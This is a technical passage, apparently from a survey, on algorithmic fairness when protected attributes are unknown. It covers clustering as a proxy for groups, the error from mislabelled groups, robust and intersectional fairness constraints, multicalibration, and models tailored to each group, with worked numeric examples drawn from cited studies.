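k-means reduces its cost most by cutting where the data are most spread out, whatever causes the spread. Suppose two equal groups are 2σ apart on income, and a second feature, distance from the nearest branch, has a spread of 3σ and no connection with the group. With σ = 1, a cut on income lowers the average squared distance to the centre by 1.36, and a cut on distance from the branch lowers it by 5.73. k-means therefore separates people who live near a branch from people who live far away, and its clusters agree with the groups 50% of the time.

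Changing the scale changes the answer:

| Scaling | Reduction from cutting on income | Reduction from cutting on distance from the branch | Agreement with groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.36 | 5.73 | 50% |
| Divide each feature by its overall spread | 0.68 | 0.64 | 84% |
| Divide each feature by its spread within a group | 1.36 | 0.64 | 84% |

Analysts routinely divide by the overall spread, and here it works, but only narrowly. With a few hundred people, chance could easily make the clusters split on the wrong feature. The margin is thin because the gap between the groups adds to the overall spread of income, so dividing by that spread shrinks the feature that separates them. If distance from the branch had started with a spread of σ, the reductions would have been 1.36 and 0.64 without scaling, and standardising would have removed almost all of that margin. Dividing by the spread within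 each group avoids this, but the lender would need to know the groups to do it.

This example also shows where Ndaoud's finding that other people's labels hardly help stops applying. That result assumes equal noise in every direction. Here, the lender would quickly learn from a small sample of people with known groups that distance from the branch is irrelevant.

### Mixture models and density-based clustering

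Mixture models replace distances with probabilities. Park, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Fair Model-Based Clustering*, define a finite mixture as a distribution

f(x) = π₁f₁(x) + … + π_K f_K(x)

where f_k describes the people in component k, often as a normal distribution, and π_k is that component's share of the population. The probability that a person with features x belongs to component k is π_k f_k(x)/f(x). A common fitting method alternates between calculating these probabilities and re-estimating the components from them.

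Density-based methods identify clusters as crowded regions separated by sparser ones. On one feature, that means at least two peaks with a dip between them. As Schilling and colleagues explain, an equal mix of two normal groups with the same spread has two peaks only if their centres are more than 2σ apart. A normal curve bends downwards within σ of its centre and upwards beyond that, so the midpoint is a dip only if it is more than σ from both centres. Men's and women's heights form a single peak because their centres are only 1.8σ apart. A 30% minority forms its own peak only if the centres are at least about 2.7σ apart, and by the same kind of calculation a 10% minority needs about 3.3σ.

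| Problem for k-means | Mixture model | Density-based clustering |
|---|---|---|
| Groups overlap | Cannot beat the same error limit | Finds one cluster up to 2σ |
| No groups exist | Can settle on one component, if the analyst lets the data decide the number | Correctly finds one cluster |
| 10% minority at 2σ | Can learn the 10% share and reach 7% errors, but misses over half the minority | Finds one cluster |
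| Wider unrelated feature | Escapes if each feature can have its own spread and the unrelated one is roughly normal | Finds one cluster at 2σ; with a wider gap, can escape, though many algorithms are sensitive to units |

Mixture models can avoid three of the four problems under favourable conditions, but they need much more data when groups overlap heavily and can go wrong when features aren't normally distributed. Density-based clustering avoids finding groups that don't exist, but it also misses groups that a mixture model could partly recover.

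A mixture model can also be useful without assigning individuals to the correct groups. *PAC Learning Mixtures of Axis-Aligned Gaussians with No Separation Assumption* gives an algorithm that learns the overall distribution of a mixture no matter how close its components are. It describes clustering as "simply not possible" in that setting, because many different mixtures could plausibly have produced the same data.

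### How much separation the theorems require

With more than two groups, each person has more wrong centres to land near. The chance that someone is closer to a particular wrong centre than to their own falls roughly like e^(−Δ²/8σ²), so with k groups the gap Δ has to grow with √(log k) to keep the total chance small. As a rough guide, k·e^(−Δ²/8σ²) drops to 1 when the gap is about 3.3σ for four groups and 7.4σ for the 1,024 intersectional groups in the earlier example.

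Regev and Vijayaraghavan (2017), in *On Learning Mixtures of Well-Separated Gaussians*, study normal components with equal spread in every direction. They prove that a number of samples polynomial in k is enough to learn the components when the gaps between them exceed a constant times √(log k), but that the number needed grows faster than any polynomial when the gaps are of a smaller order. Finding the clusters in a reasonable time is a separate problem, which Li and Liu (2021) nearly solve in *Clustering Mixtures with Almost Optimal Separation in Polynomial Time*. Their algorithm needs gaps of order (log k)^(1/2 + c), where c can be any positive number.

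A polynomial number of samples can still be enormous. *The low-degree sample complexity of clustering Gaussian mixtures* (Carpentier and Verzelen, 2026) studies cases with more groups than features, where a common shortcut, looking for the directions in which the data vary most, breaks down. For example, if four equal groups are centred at (Δ, 0), (−Δ, 0), (0, Δ) and (0, −Δ), the data vary equally in every direction, so the shortcut reveals nothing about the groups.

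For 1,000 groups with random centres and 100 features, their formulas suggest that around 14,500 records could be enough at small gaps with unlimited computing time, while the fast methods they analyse would need about a billion. The formulas leave out some factors, so these figures are useful mainly for comparison. The comparison also covers only fast algorithms based on low-degree polynomials. These usually do as well as the best fast algorithms known, but a recent result disproved the standard conjecture that when they fail, every fast algorithm fails.

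The more serious limitation for substitution is that the theorems guarantee only the recovery of a mixture's components, which need not correspond to women and men. Rexhepi and Brestovci (2026), in *Bimodality of body height and weight in Albanian adolescents at biological maturity*, fitted mixture models to measurements of 2,622 school leavers. Two components described height better than one in the full sample but not within each sex, so those components reflected sex. Two components also described weight better, but this held within each sex as well, where the model had found a heavier subgroup. An analyst with only the weights could not have told whether the components corresponded to sex.

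### No clustering is right for every purpose

It might seem that a better general-purpose algorithm would settle these cases. Kleinberg (2002), in *An Impossibility Theorem for Clustering*, gives a reason to doubt it, by proving that no method for dividing a dataset into clusters has all three of these properties:

- **Scale invariance:** multiplying every distance by the same number leaves the clusters unchanged.
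- **Richness:** every possible division of the people is the answer for some set of distances.
- **Consistency:** moving members of the same cluster closer together, and different clusters farther apart, leaves the clusters unchanged.

A short proof starts by supposing that a method has all three properties. By richness, some set of distances d₁ makes it put everyone in one cluster, and another set d₂, for the same people, makes it produce two. If all of d₂ is shrunk by a common factor until every distance is smaller than its counterpart in d₁, scale invariance requires the method to still produce two clusters. But going from d₁ to the shrunken distances only brings members of one cluster closer together, so consistency requires the method to produce one cluster, which is a contradiction.

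k-means with a fixed k gives up richness, since it can never return a different number of clusters. A rule that joins everyone within $1,000 of each other gives up scale invariance.

Consistency is the most disputed of the three. Moving people closer together unevenly can split one loose cluster into two tight ones, and it is hard to see why a method should have to ignore that. *Hierarchical Clustering Can Jointly Satisfy Richness, Consistency, and Scale Invariance* (Kuroda, Dreveton and colleagues, 2026) avoids the conflict by letting a method return clusters within clusters, so it can keep the original cluster and add the two new ones inside it. Versions of all three properties are compatible in this setting, but infinitely many methods satisfy them. Any finite collection of these methods is guaranteed to agree only on clusters that are far enough apart, which are also the easy cases in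 the separation table.

Ben-David (2018), in *Clustering*, makes the argument in practical terms. If points are spread evenly along a long line, putting all close neighbours together creates one cluster with very dissimilar ends, while keeping every cluster compact separates some close neighbours. Which matters more depends on the task. Someone removing duplicate patient records must avoid merging different patients' records, while someone predicting how a fungus will spread should keep neighbouring plants together. School districts need to be roughly equal in size. Ben-David complains that users nonetheless choose an algorithm because it is fast, familiar or already in their software.

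Dickerson and colleagues add that the role of the clustering cost depends on the application. When a city places fire stations, short distances are the goal, but in data analysis the cost is only a proxy for finding structure, which the analyst often can't define precisely.

Clusters could still match protected groups, but a lower k-means cost is no sign that they do, as the example with distance from the branch showed. Ben-David suggests that someone who knows the subject should cluster a small sample by hand to guide the algorithm. A lender would have to find out some people's sex or race to do this, and it could then use those labels to train a model to infer the attribute directly.

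### Learned representations

Clustering can also be run on a learned representation instead of the raw features. A learned representation is a list of numbers that a neural network computes for each record, so that similar records are close together. If the two groups are 4σ apart in that representation, k-means will mislabel only 2% of people.

The error limit still applies to the original inputs. Any cut in the new representation corresponds to some rule on those inputs, so if the best such rule mislabels 16% of people, no network that uses only those inputs can do better. The network can, however, fix the scaling, for example by shrinking distance from the branch until income dominates. It can also start from richer data, such as text or photographs, that contain many weak clues. Sixty-four independent clues with gaps of σ/2 would give a combined gap of 4σ.

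Good representations and good clustering methods can reinforce each other. In He's paper, training a network together with equilibrium k-means improved clustering accuracy by 35% over ordinary k-means on an imbalanced set of handwritten digits. But digits differ visibly in shape, which is most of what such images contain.

When the data describe people, whether clusters match groups depends largely on what the network learned to do. Training a network to predict repayment tends to make it separate likely repayers from likely defaulters, but separate women from men only as far as sex helps with that prediction. If women and men repay at the same rate, the network's clusters could be very far apart and still contain no information about sex. Experiments with trained models can check whether this happens.

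## Mathematical analysis of fairness constraints on wrong or overlapping groups

Suppose the lender treats two clusters as women and men and compares the model's approval rates between them. Some people are in the wrong cluster, so the comparison is inaccurate. The size of the error depends on how many people are misplaced and on whether misplacement is related to the model's decisions.

### How wrong labels shrink a gap

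Let p₁ and p₂ be the approval rates of the two true groups. Assume for now that, among people of the same group, the model's decision is independent of the cluster. Each cluster's approval rate is then a weighted average of p₁ and p₂. For cluster 1 it is

p₁ · P(group 1 | cluster 1) + p₂ · P(group 2 | cluster 1)

and the same holds for cluster 2. The two shares in a cluster add up to 1, so subtracting one rate from the other gives

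measured gap = (p₁ − p₂) · [P(group 1 | cluster 1) − P(group 1 | cluster 2)]

The bracket lies between −1 and 1, so the measured gap is never larger than the true one. With equal groups and the same error rate e in both, the bracket is 1 − 2e. For the error rates calculated earlier for normal distributions, a true gap of 20 points shrinks like this:

| Gap between group centres | People mislabelled | Measured gap |
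|---|---|---|
| σ | 31% | 8 points |
| 2σ | 16% | 14 points |
| 4σ | 2% | 19 points |

Clusters show less of the gap between groups when the minority is small. In the earlier example of a 10% minority 2σ from the majority, k-means produced one cluster with a 22% minority share and another with less than 1%. The bracketed term is about 0.22, so a 20-point gap between the groups appears as a gap of about 4 points between the clusters. Among the six loan applicants, both clusters were one third female, so the bracketed term is zero and the clusters can't show any gap between the groups.

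The formula implies that errors in group assignment are less of a problem for constraints than for audits. If a developer forces the measured gap to zero, the true gap must also be zero, unless 1 − 2e is zero. If the developer allows a measured gap of 2 points, the true gap can be 2/(1 − 2e) points, or about 5 points at a 31% error rate. A developer who knows the error rate can therefore compensate by setting a stricter tolerance.

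### When predictions and clusters share features

This analysis depends on the independence assumption, which usually fails because the model and the clustering use the same features. For example, an income that puts someone in the wrong cluster will often also change the model's decision about them.

Suppose there are 100 men and 100 women, and each cluster has 84 people of one sex and 16 of the other. The model could make these decisions:

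| | Men approved | Women approved | Approval rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly male cluster | 50 of 84 | 0 of 16 | 50% |
| Mostly female cluster | 16 of 16 | 34 of 84 | 50% |
| Everyone | 66 of 100 | 34 of 100 | 50% |

The measured gap between the clusters is zero, but the true gap is 32 points. If the model instead approved everyone in the mostly male cluster and no one else, the measured gap would be 100 points and the true gap 68. The measured gap can therefore be smaller or larger than the true gap, and a constraint on the clusters does not rule out the pattern in the table.

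Guessing people's group more accurately does not necessarily give a more accurate measure of fairness. *Evaluating Fairness of Machine Learning Models Under Uncertain and Incomplete Information* (Awasthi, Beutel and colleagues, 2021) constructs a case where the best possible guess gives a worse measure than a coin toss. In terms of loans, the model approves everyone who has a certain feature. Among people who would repay, half the women and half the men have it, so their approval rates are equal. Among people who would default, every man has it and no woman does. The best guess is therefore that anyone with the feature is a man and anyone without it is a woman, which is right for four people in six. But then everyone guessed to be a man is approved and everyone guessed to be a woman is rejected, so the measured gap among people who would repay is 100 points, when the true gap is zero.

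Errors were less extreme on real data. Awasthi and colleagues trained seven classifiers to guess gender on the Adult dataset, then used the guesses to measure the gap in true positive rates of a model that predicts income. The true gap was 11.5 points. The classifiers were 82.7% to 84.5% accurate, but their estimates ranged from 10.3 to 20.5 points. The least accurate classifier came closest, at 12.0. Six of the seven overstated the gap, which under independence could happen only by chance.

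Even when independence holds, it matters how the errors are split between the groups. With equal groups and a 16% error rate in each, the bracketed term is 0.68. If all the errors fall on one group, so that 32% of women are labelled as men and no men are labelled as women, it rises to 0.76, because the group labelled female then contains only women. Awasthi and colleagues prove that for equal groups and a fixed number of errors, the most uneven split always distorts the gap least. An uneven split is an odd goal for a fairness tool, and it is the right one only under the independence assumption.

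One remedy is to divide the measured gap by the bracketed term, estimated from a few people whose group is known. Awasthi and colleagues tried this on 2,883 English and German footballers. One model predicted from age and playing ability whether each player earned more than the median, and another guessed nationality from the player's name, with a 25% error rate. A name should carry little information about ability once nationality is known, so independence is plausible. The true gap averaged 14 points. Using the guesses directly gave an average error of 8.3 points, and dividing by a correction estimated from 250 players of known nationality reduced it to 4.6. With only 100 such players, the corrected estimate was off by 5.4 points, while the gap measured directly on those 100 was off by 8.4.

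On the Adult dataset, where independence clearly fails, the correction made the estimate worse. Awasthi and colleagues found it more useful there to ask for the true gender of the people the classifier was least certain about. They also prove that some such data is unavoidable, since two populations can have identical features, outcomes, guesses and decisions while the true gap is zero in one and 100 points in the other.

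### Constraints that allow for wrong labels

*Robust Optimization for Fairness with Noisy Protected Groups* (Wang, Guo and colleagues, 2020) gives a worst-case guarantee that does not assume independence. If a model meets a constraint exactly on the noisy groups, and each noisy group is the same size as the corresponding true group, then no true group can miss the constraint by more than the share of its members with the wrong label. In the table of 200 applicants, 16% of women are in the wrong cluster, and women's approval rate is 34% against 50% overall. This 16-point shortfall equals the bound, so the bound can't be tightened without more information.

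Wang and colleagues propose two ways to close the remaining gap. The first requires the constraint to hold for every group that differs from the noisy group by no more than the known error rate. The second starts from a table of how many members of each true group are in each noisy group, then requires the constraint to hold under the worst assignment of individuals to true groups that fits the table. The second method seems better suited to clusters, because the noisy groups don't have to correspond one to one with the true groups. For example, a lender could use it with ten clusters and two sexes if it knew the share of women in each cluster. Wang and colleagues left experiments with different numbers of noisy and true groups to future work.

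They tested both robust methods on Adult, with three racial groups, and on Taiwanese credit-card data, with three levels of education, after changing the recorded group of 10% to 50% of people at random. With ordinary constraints on the noisy groups, violations for the true groups grew as the noise increased. The robust methods met the constraints on average at every noise level, but they made more prediction errors, increasingly so as the noise grew. With the correct racial groups, meeting the constraint on Adult raised the error rate only from 14.47% to 14.59%. Random changes are also an easier test than clustering errors, because clustering tends to misplace people whose features are unusual for their group.

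A worst-case guarantee can be too restrictive to be practical. If the lender knows only that each cluster of 100 is split 84 to 16, it must approve at most 5 of the 200 applicants, or at least 195, to guarantee that approval rates for men and women differ by no more than 5 percentage points. For any number in between, some assignment of men and women within the clusters would break the limit.

*Robust Fair Clustering with Group Membership Uncertainty Sets* (Duppala, Luque and colleagues, 2024) applies the same idea to balanced clusters. The analyst sets a limit on how many group labels could be wrong, and the algorithm looks for k-center clusters in which each group's share stays within set bounds wherever the errors are. Suppose up to five labels are wrong in each direction, and each group must make up 40% to 60% of every cluster. All the errors could be in one cluster, so each group's recorded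 share of a 100-person cluster must be between 45% and 55%, and no cluster of fewer than 50 people can be guaranteed to meet the bounds.

### Weak proxies that err independently

*Weak Proxies are Sufficient and Preferable for Fairness with Missing Sensitive Attributes* (Zhu, Yao and colleagues, 2022) defends the use of inaccurate proxies. It agrees that a single inaccurate proxy is misleading, and its formula for the error under independence is a rearrangement of the one above. But it shows that three inaccurate proxies can be enough to recover the true gap, with no labelled data beyond that used to build the proxies. Each proxy must do better than guessing, and the proxies' errors must be independent of one another within each true group.

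The method works because the proxies' agreement reveals their accuracy. In a simplified version with two groups, suppose proxy i has the same error rate eᵢ for both groups, and proxies i and j agree on a share aᵢⱼ of people. Then

2aᵢⱼ − 1 = (1 − 2eᵢ)(1 − 2eⱼ)

Three proxies give three such equations for three unknown error rates. If every pair of proxies agrees on 57.3% of people, each product is about 0.146, so each factor is about 0.38 and each error rate is 31%. With equal groups, dividing a measured gap of 8 points by 0.38 recovers a gap of roughly 20 points. The full method also handles unequal error rates. It can estimate them separately for approved and refused people, so the proxies' errors don't need to be independent of the model's decisions.

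Zhu and colleagues tested the correction on COMPAS, a dataset of criminal defendants, using three classifiers that predict race from names with an average accuracy of 69%. For demographic parity, uncorrected estimates were off by 41% to 51% of the true gap, depending on the model under test. The better of two corrected versions was off by 11% to 31%. The other, which estimated error rates separately by decision, did much worse. All three classifiers used names, so their errors were probably not independent. On photographs of celebrities, where the researchers added independent noise, the uncorrected error reached 78% for a proxy with 58% accuracy, and the two corrected versions were off by 9% and 20%.

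If the three proxies were clusterings of the same features, they would tend to misplace the same people, which breaks the requirement. Using separate features for each clustering, such as income for one and purchases for another, might come closer to meeting it. A worse problem is that agreement shows only that the proxies have something in common. If all three clusterings mostly followed age, they would agree well, and the method would accurately estimate the gap between old and young. Zhu and colleagues avoid this problem because their proxies come from models that other people had already trained to predict race or gender.

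### People who belong to several groups

Even when the labels are correct, an ordinary clustering puts each person in only one cluster, while people belong to several protected groups. *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering* (Kearns, Neel and colleagues, 2017) gives an example in which half the population is black and half white, with equal numbers of men and women in each half. A model approves all the black men and all the white women, and no one else. It approves 50% of men, women, black people and white people, but no black women or white men. A lender comparing two clusters that perfectly matched either sex or race would find no disparity in approval rates.

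A supervised constraint can count a black woman as a woman, as a black person and as a black woman, just as some of the clustering algorithms described earlier do. The question is how many groups to include. Ten two-valued attributes give 20 overlapping groups or 1,024 separate cells. With 10,240 people, the two choices compare as follows:

| | 20 overlapping groups | 1,024 cells |
|---|---|---|
| Average group size, if every attribute splits people evenly | 5,120 | 10 |
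| 95% margin of error for an approval rate near 50% | ±1.4 points | ±31 points |
| Expected size of the smallest group, if every attribute has an independent 20% minority | 2,048 | 0.001 |

Giving each cell the 5,120 people that an overlapping group has would take more than 5 million records. Yang and colleagues instead count every group that any subset of the attributes can define, such as older black women of any religion. Each attribute is either fixed at one of its two values or left open, which gives 3^10, or 59,049, overlapping groups, more than either of the other two choices.

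Kearns and colleagues deal with tiny groups by weighting each group's gap by its size:

(group's share of the population) · |group's approval rate − overall approval rate| ≤ γ

This keeps the data requirement modest. By a standard bound, about 18,000 records are enough to estimate, within 1 percentage point, the share of the population that is both approved and in a given cell. About 53,000 are enough for all 1,024 cells at once. But the weighting also weakens the protection. At γ = 0.01, a group that makes up half the population can be 2 percentage points from the overall rate, a group of 5% can be 20 points away, and a group of 1% has no protection.

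Finding the worst-treated group is the harder part. Kearns and colleagues prove that it is equivalent to a known learning problem, predicting the model's decisions from the protected attributes slightly better than chance. If some group gets different treatment, then membership of it helps to predict the decision. This problem is computationally hard in the worst case, but many learning algorithms often do well on real data. Kearns and colleagues use linear regression, which is fast but can miss unfair treatment, so finding none does not prove that the model is fair. In their example of black men and white women, a regression on race and sex finds nothing because neither attribute predicts the decision without the other.

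Their training method alternates between finding the group with the largest violation so far and retraining the model with a penalty for the violations found. The result is a random mixture of the models from all rounds. They ran it on the dataset of 1,994 US communities to predict which had high rates of violent crime, using 18 protected attributes mostly related to race. A model that always predicted low crime would be wrong 30% of the time. The method's results ranged from a 12% error rate with a weighted gap in false positive rates of 0.025 to a 21% error rate with no gap. These figures are from the training data, so they show the available trade-offs rather than how the models would do on new communities. According to *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), later experiments found that common fairness methods often satisfied constraints on single attributes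 but still left substantial gaps for intersections of attributes.

### Constraints on overlapping groups

Yang and colleagues work out what the most accurate model looks like under constraints on overlapping groups. For demographic parity, and apart from some randomisation, the best rule is to approve an applicant if

estimated chance of repaying > ½ + (sum of adjustments for the applicant's groups)

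Suppose the base cutoff is 0.50 and the adjustments are −0.05 for women, +0.05 for men, −0.10 for the minority and +0.10 for the majority. The cutoff is then 0.35 for a minority woman and 0.65 for a majority man. Each combination of groups has its own cutoff, but ten binary attributes need only 20 adjustments instead of 1,024 separately chosen cutoffs. The lender has to know each applicant's groups when it makes the decision, and it openly applies different cutoffs to different people.

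This guarantees nothing about intersections that aren't on the list. As with clusters, exact equality in every cell implies equality in the larger groups, but equality in the larger groups doesn't imply equality in every cell, as the example of the black men and white women shows. The statistical error depends on the smallest group with a constraint, so each extra intersection makes the guarantee less reliable, and it also adds computing time. On Adult, the fastest version trained in 8.5 seconds with constraints on one attribute at a time, and in 700 seconds with constraints on every combination. Kearns and colleagues' method took 2,214 seconds for the second task, with roughly the same results. The fastest version seemed to break its constraints on new data more often than the slower one.

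### Multicalibration and multi-group learning

Two other approaches require accurate predictions in every group instead of equal approval rates. A model is calibrated if, among people to whom it gives a 70% chance of repaying, about 70% do repay. *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* (2017) introduced multicalibration, which requires calibration within every group in a chosen collection, where the groups can overlap.

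Suppose a model predicts a 70% chance of repayment for each of 1,000 people, and 700 of them repay. If 100 of the 1,000 are minority women and only 50 of those repay, the model is calibrated overall but overestimates minority women's repayment rate by 20 percentage points. One fix is to lower the prediction for those 100 to 50%, then look for another group and prediction level where the average prediction doesn't match the repayment rate. A later correction can disturb an earlier one because the groups overlap. The process still ends, since every correction reduces the average squared error of the predictions (by 0.1 × 0.2² = 0.004 in this case), and that error can't fall below zero.

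*Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* proves that a multicalibrated predictor exists for any collection of large groups, and that it need be only slightly more complex than the descriptions of the groups. The groups must be large because corrections for small ones rest on little data. Finding which group to correct is also computationally hard in the worst case, for much the same reason as in Kearns and colleagues' audit. Multicalibration doesn't guarantee equal approval rates, since even a perfect predictor, which is calibrated in every group, can violate demographic parity.

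Multi-group learning compares models by their errors. For a chosen class of models H and a collection of groups, it asks for a single predictor h such that, in every group g,

error of h in g ≤ (lowest error in g of any model in H) + ε

If the pooled model and all the group-specific models belong to H, no group could gain more than ε by switching to any of them. Rationality and envy-freeness therefore both hold up to ε, and a minority woman doesn't have to choose which of her groups' models to use.

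A simple method starts with the pooled model. Whenever some model in H beats the current predictor by more than ε in some group, the method uses that model for everyone in the group, overriding earlier choices. This may harm people in an overlapping group, but a later override can repair the damage. Each override lowers the overall error by at least ε times the group's share of the population. If the pooled model is wrong 15% of the time, ε is 2 percentage points and every group has at least 10% of the people, the method makes at most 75 overrides. The final predictor may be a long list of exceptions that is fairly hard to interpret. The guarantee is also only relative to the models in H, so if they all predict poorly for minority women, poor predictions satisfy it.

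### Language models and the need for group data

Recent work extends group constraints to commercial language models, which users can prompt but can't retrain. In *Group Fairness Meets the Black Box*, Xian, Wan and Zhao (2025) prompt the model for the probabilities of both the outcome and the person's group, for example whether someone earns over $50,000 and what race they are. They then train a small classifier on those probabilities under an ordinary fairness constraint, using people whose outcomes and groups are known. The trained classifier uses the language model's estimated group probabilities, so it doesn't need the person's recorded group. Across five datasets it balanced accuracy and fairness well, and with little training data it outperformed fair classifiers trained directly on tabular features.

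Their formulation gives each person one value of one attribute. It could handle overlapping groups by treating every combination of attributes as a separate value, but ten binary attributes and two outcomes would make 2,048 possible answers to a single prompt. The interface to GPT-4o, the closed model in their experiments, returned probabilities for only the 20 most likely answers. Splitting the question into several prompts would help with this limit, but there would still be too few training examples for each combination.

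All of these methods need group data at some stage. Overlapping constraints and the language-model method need it for the training set, and the robust constraints need at least the proxy's error rates. Such rates may already exist for familiar proxies, because a census can show how often a postcode gives the wrong socioeconomic group. But a lender that wants to know the share of women in its new clusters would have to ask some of the people in them, since no census covers those clusters.

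Multicalibration comes closest to an exception. A developer can use rules on ordinary features to define groups, such as everyone with a certain income and job history, and calibrate the model on all of them without knowing anyone's sex or race. The guarantee extends to women if one of the rules happens to pick them out, but checking this requires data on sex.

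## Evidence that some people do better with another group's model

A constraint such as demographic parity compares how a model treats different groups. Another test of fairness is whether each group would be better off with a different model. If women would get more accurate predictions from the men's model, or from a pooled model that ignores sex, using their sex has made their predictions worse, however small the gap between women and men.

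### Preferred treatment

Zafar, Valera and colleagues (2017), in *From Parity to Preference-based Notions of Fairness in Classification*, take this idea from economics, where a division of goods is envy-free if nobody would rather have someone else's share. They measure a group's benefit B_z(θ) as the share of group z who would get a favourable decision from model θ. A set of group-specific models gives preferred treatment if no group would benefit more from another group's model:

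B_z(θ_z) ≥ B_z(θ_z′) for all groups z and z′

With a pooled model, no group can do better under another group's model, because everyone shares the same one. The analyst can also count only people who merit a favourable decision, such as applicants who would repay.

Zafar and colleagues trained separate logistic regressions for women and men in the Adult dataset, and for black and white people in COMPAS and in records of New York police stops. Without a constraint, at least one group in every dataset would have got more favourable decisions from the other group's model. Requiring preferred treatment, meaning that each group does at least as well under its own model as under the other's, fixed this with almost no loss of accuracy. Requiring a single model to give both groups equal benefits lowered accuracy a lot.

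"From Parity to Preference-based Notions of Fairness in Classification" also defines preferred impact, which requires each group to get at least as many favourable decisions as it would from a model that gives groups equal benefits. On 20,000 artificial records, accuracy was 87% for separate unconstrained models, 57% with equal benefits and 76% with preferred impact. Requiring both preferred treatment and preferred impact reduced accuracy further on some data. On the Adult dataset, the model meeting both conditions was slightly less accurate than the equal-benefit model.

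### Decoupled models

In *Decoupled classifiers for fair and efficient machine learning*, Dwork, Immorlica and colleagues (2017) consider accuracy instead of favourable decisions. They train a separate model for each group and call the result decoupled. In their main example, one feature predicts the outcome perfectly in both groups, but high values mean a positive outcome in the majority and a negative one in the minority. The most accurate linear model that ignores group membership is right about everyone in the majority and wrong about everyone in the minority. Adding membership as a feature doesn't solve the problem, because a linear model must still give the first feature the same weight for everyone. No such model can be right more than half the time in both groups, but two separate models make no errors.

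The cost of coupling is the largest difference, over all data distributions, between the error of the best shared model and that of the best set of separate models. It is at least 1/4 for linear classifiers and for decision trees of limited size. So in some populations, whichever shared model the developer picks, some group could cut its error rate by 25 percentage points with another model of the same type. This is a worst case, and we can infer little about typical data from it.

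A drawback of training separate models is that each learns from fewer people. Dwork and colleagues reduce this problem by training each group's model on everyone but giving people outside the group a lower weight, between 0 and 1. They tried this on more than 40 public datasets, using an arbitrary two-valued feature in place of a protected attribute. The method improved predictions much more often than it worsened them. But when each model was trained only on its own group, a single model with group membership as a feature clearly beat the separate models on a number of datasets.

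Dwork and colleagues warn that some jurisdictions prohibit using different models for different groups in tasks such as hiring.

### Rationality and envy-freeness

Ustun, Liu and Parkes (2019), in *Fairness without Harm*, combine the two ideas by applying envy-freeness to accuracy. Let R_z(h) be the error rate of model h in group z, h_z the group's own model and h_0 the pooled model. They require:

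- **Rationality:** R_z(h_z) ≤ R_z(h_0) for every group z.
- **Envy-freeness:** R_z(h_z) ≤ R_z(h_z′) for all groups z and z′.

Both conditions concern errors on new people, not on the training data. Ustun and colleagues have medicine in mind, where a doctor should do what is best for each patient and avoid harm. They think equality between groups is a better aim in hiring and sentencing.

In one of their examples, requiring equal accuracy leaves both groups worse off than separate models would. Group A has 604 people and group B has 600, and the features relate to the outcome in opposite ways in the two groups. A's best model has an error rate of 33% on A and 67% on B. Because A has four more people, this model also makes the fewest errors on the two groups combined. A single model required to be equally accurate for both groups has an error rate of 50% on each, while separate models have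 an error rate of 33% on each.

A developer can easily meet both conditions on training data by choosing, for each group, the model of a given type that makes the fewest errors in that group. But a model that fits a small group's training data perfectly may reflect accidents of the sample. Common methods such as logistic regression can fail to meet the conditions even on training data, because they minimise a smooth substitute for the number of errors, which a few unusual people can strongly affect.

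### Deciding which groups get their own model

With several attributes, training a model for every combination may leave too few people for some of them. Ustun and colleagues therefore use a tree to decide where separate models are worthwhile:

1. Start with the pooled model for everyone.
2. Try splitting each current group by every attribute not yet used there, such as sex or age band, and train a model for each part. Skip splits that leave too few people.
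3. Keep the split with the lowest estimated risk of breaking rationality or envy-freeness, save the resulting set of models, and repeat until no splits remain.
4. Test every saved set on held-out data. For each combination of attributes, compare the assigned model with the pooled model and with every other model in the set. Discard the set if there is significant evidence that some combination would do better with another model.
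5. From the remaining sets, choose the one that best meets a stated goal, such as the lowest error rate for the worst-off group.

The result might be one model for young men, one for older men and one for all women. The fourth step still tests young women and older women separately, so a model that suits women on average can fail the test if it harms either group. The test counts the people for whom only one of the two models is right, and checks whether the split between the models is too uneven to be due to chance.

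The table compares this method with separate logistic regressions for every combination of attributes. A violation is a statistically significant one on test data.

| Dataset | Combinations | Violations, separate regressions | Violations, tree | Models in the tree | Largest gain for any group, tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult income | 12 | 1 | 0 | 9 | 10.0 points |
| Sleep apnea | 6 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 30.8 points |
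| Rearrest | 6 | 3 | 0 | 2 | 2.2 points |
| Lung cancer | 4 | 1 | 0 | 4 | 2.8 points |
| Rearrest for violence | 6 | 0 | 0 | 6 | 14.4 points |

The zeros in the table depend on how the tree's models are trained as well as on the tree itself. When Ustun and colleagues built the tree from logistic regressions, violations remained in four of the five datasets. The version in the table directly minimises the number of errors, which is intractable in the worst case but often took only minutes here. Avoiding harm can also mean giving up some benefit. On the rearrest data, separate regressions improved accuracy by up to 11.5 points for one group but produced three violations. The method also does not aim to narrow the gaps between groups, and on Adult the largest gap in accuracy grew by 1.9 points.

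### When sharing sex and age makes predictions worse

Developers more often train a single model and include attributes such as sex and age among its inputs. In *When Personalization Harms Performance*, Suriyakumar, Ghassemi and Ustun (2022) apply the same two conditions to these personalised models and call the combination fair use. Here, "another group's model" means the predictions the same model would make if a person reported a different group. Fair use holds if members of every group get the most accurate predictions on average by reporting their group truthfully, rather than by lying or leaving the question blank.

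One of their examples uses 1,152 people whom a model screens for obstructive sleep apnea, a disorder in which breathing repeatedly stops during sleep. They trained one logistic regression without sex and age and another with both. These are the error rates on the training data:

| Group | People | Without sex and age | With sex and age |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women under 30 | 48 | 38.1% | 26.8% |
| Men under 30 | 49 | 23.9% | 26.7% |
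| Women 30 to 60 | 304 | 30.3% | 29.1% |
| Men 30 to 60 | 447 | 15.4% | 15.2% |
| Women over 60 | 123 | 19.3% | 21.9% |
| Men over 60 | 181 | 11.0% | 8.2% |
| Everyone | 1,152 | 20.4% | 19.4% |

Adding sex and age helped four groups and the population as a whole, but harmed men under 30 and women over 60. There was roughly one more error among the young men and three more among the older women, so this table would be weak evidence by itself, but Suriyakumar and colleagues report that the effects also appear on test data. In their main experiments, where they first corrected for imbalances between the groups, adding sex and age raised the overall test error by 1 point. No group gained, and the worst-affected group's error rate rose by 9.6 points.

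A constructed example shows how the harm can arise. Here it is in terms of a diagnosis, where the patients' only known features are sex and age:

| Group | True condition | Errors without sex and age | Errors with sex and age |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 young women | Healthy | 0 | 24 |
| 25 young men | Ill | 25 | 0 |
| 25 older women | Ill | 25 | 0 |
| 27 older men | Healthy | 0 | 0 |
| Total | | 50 | 24 |

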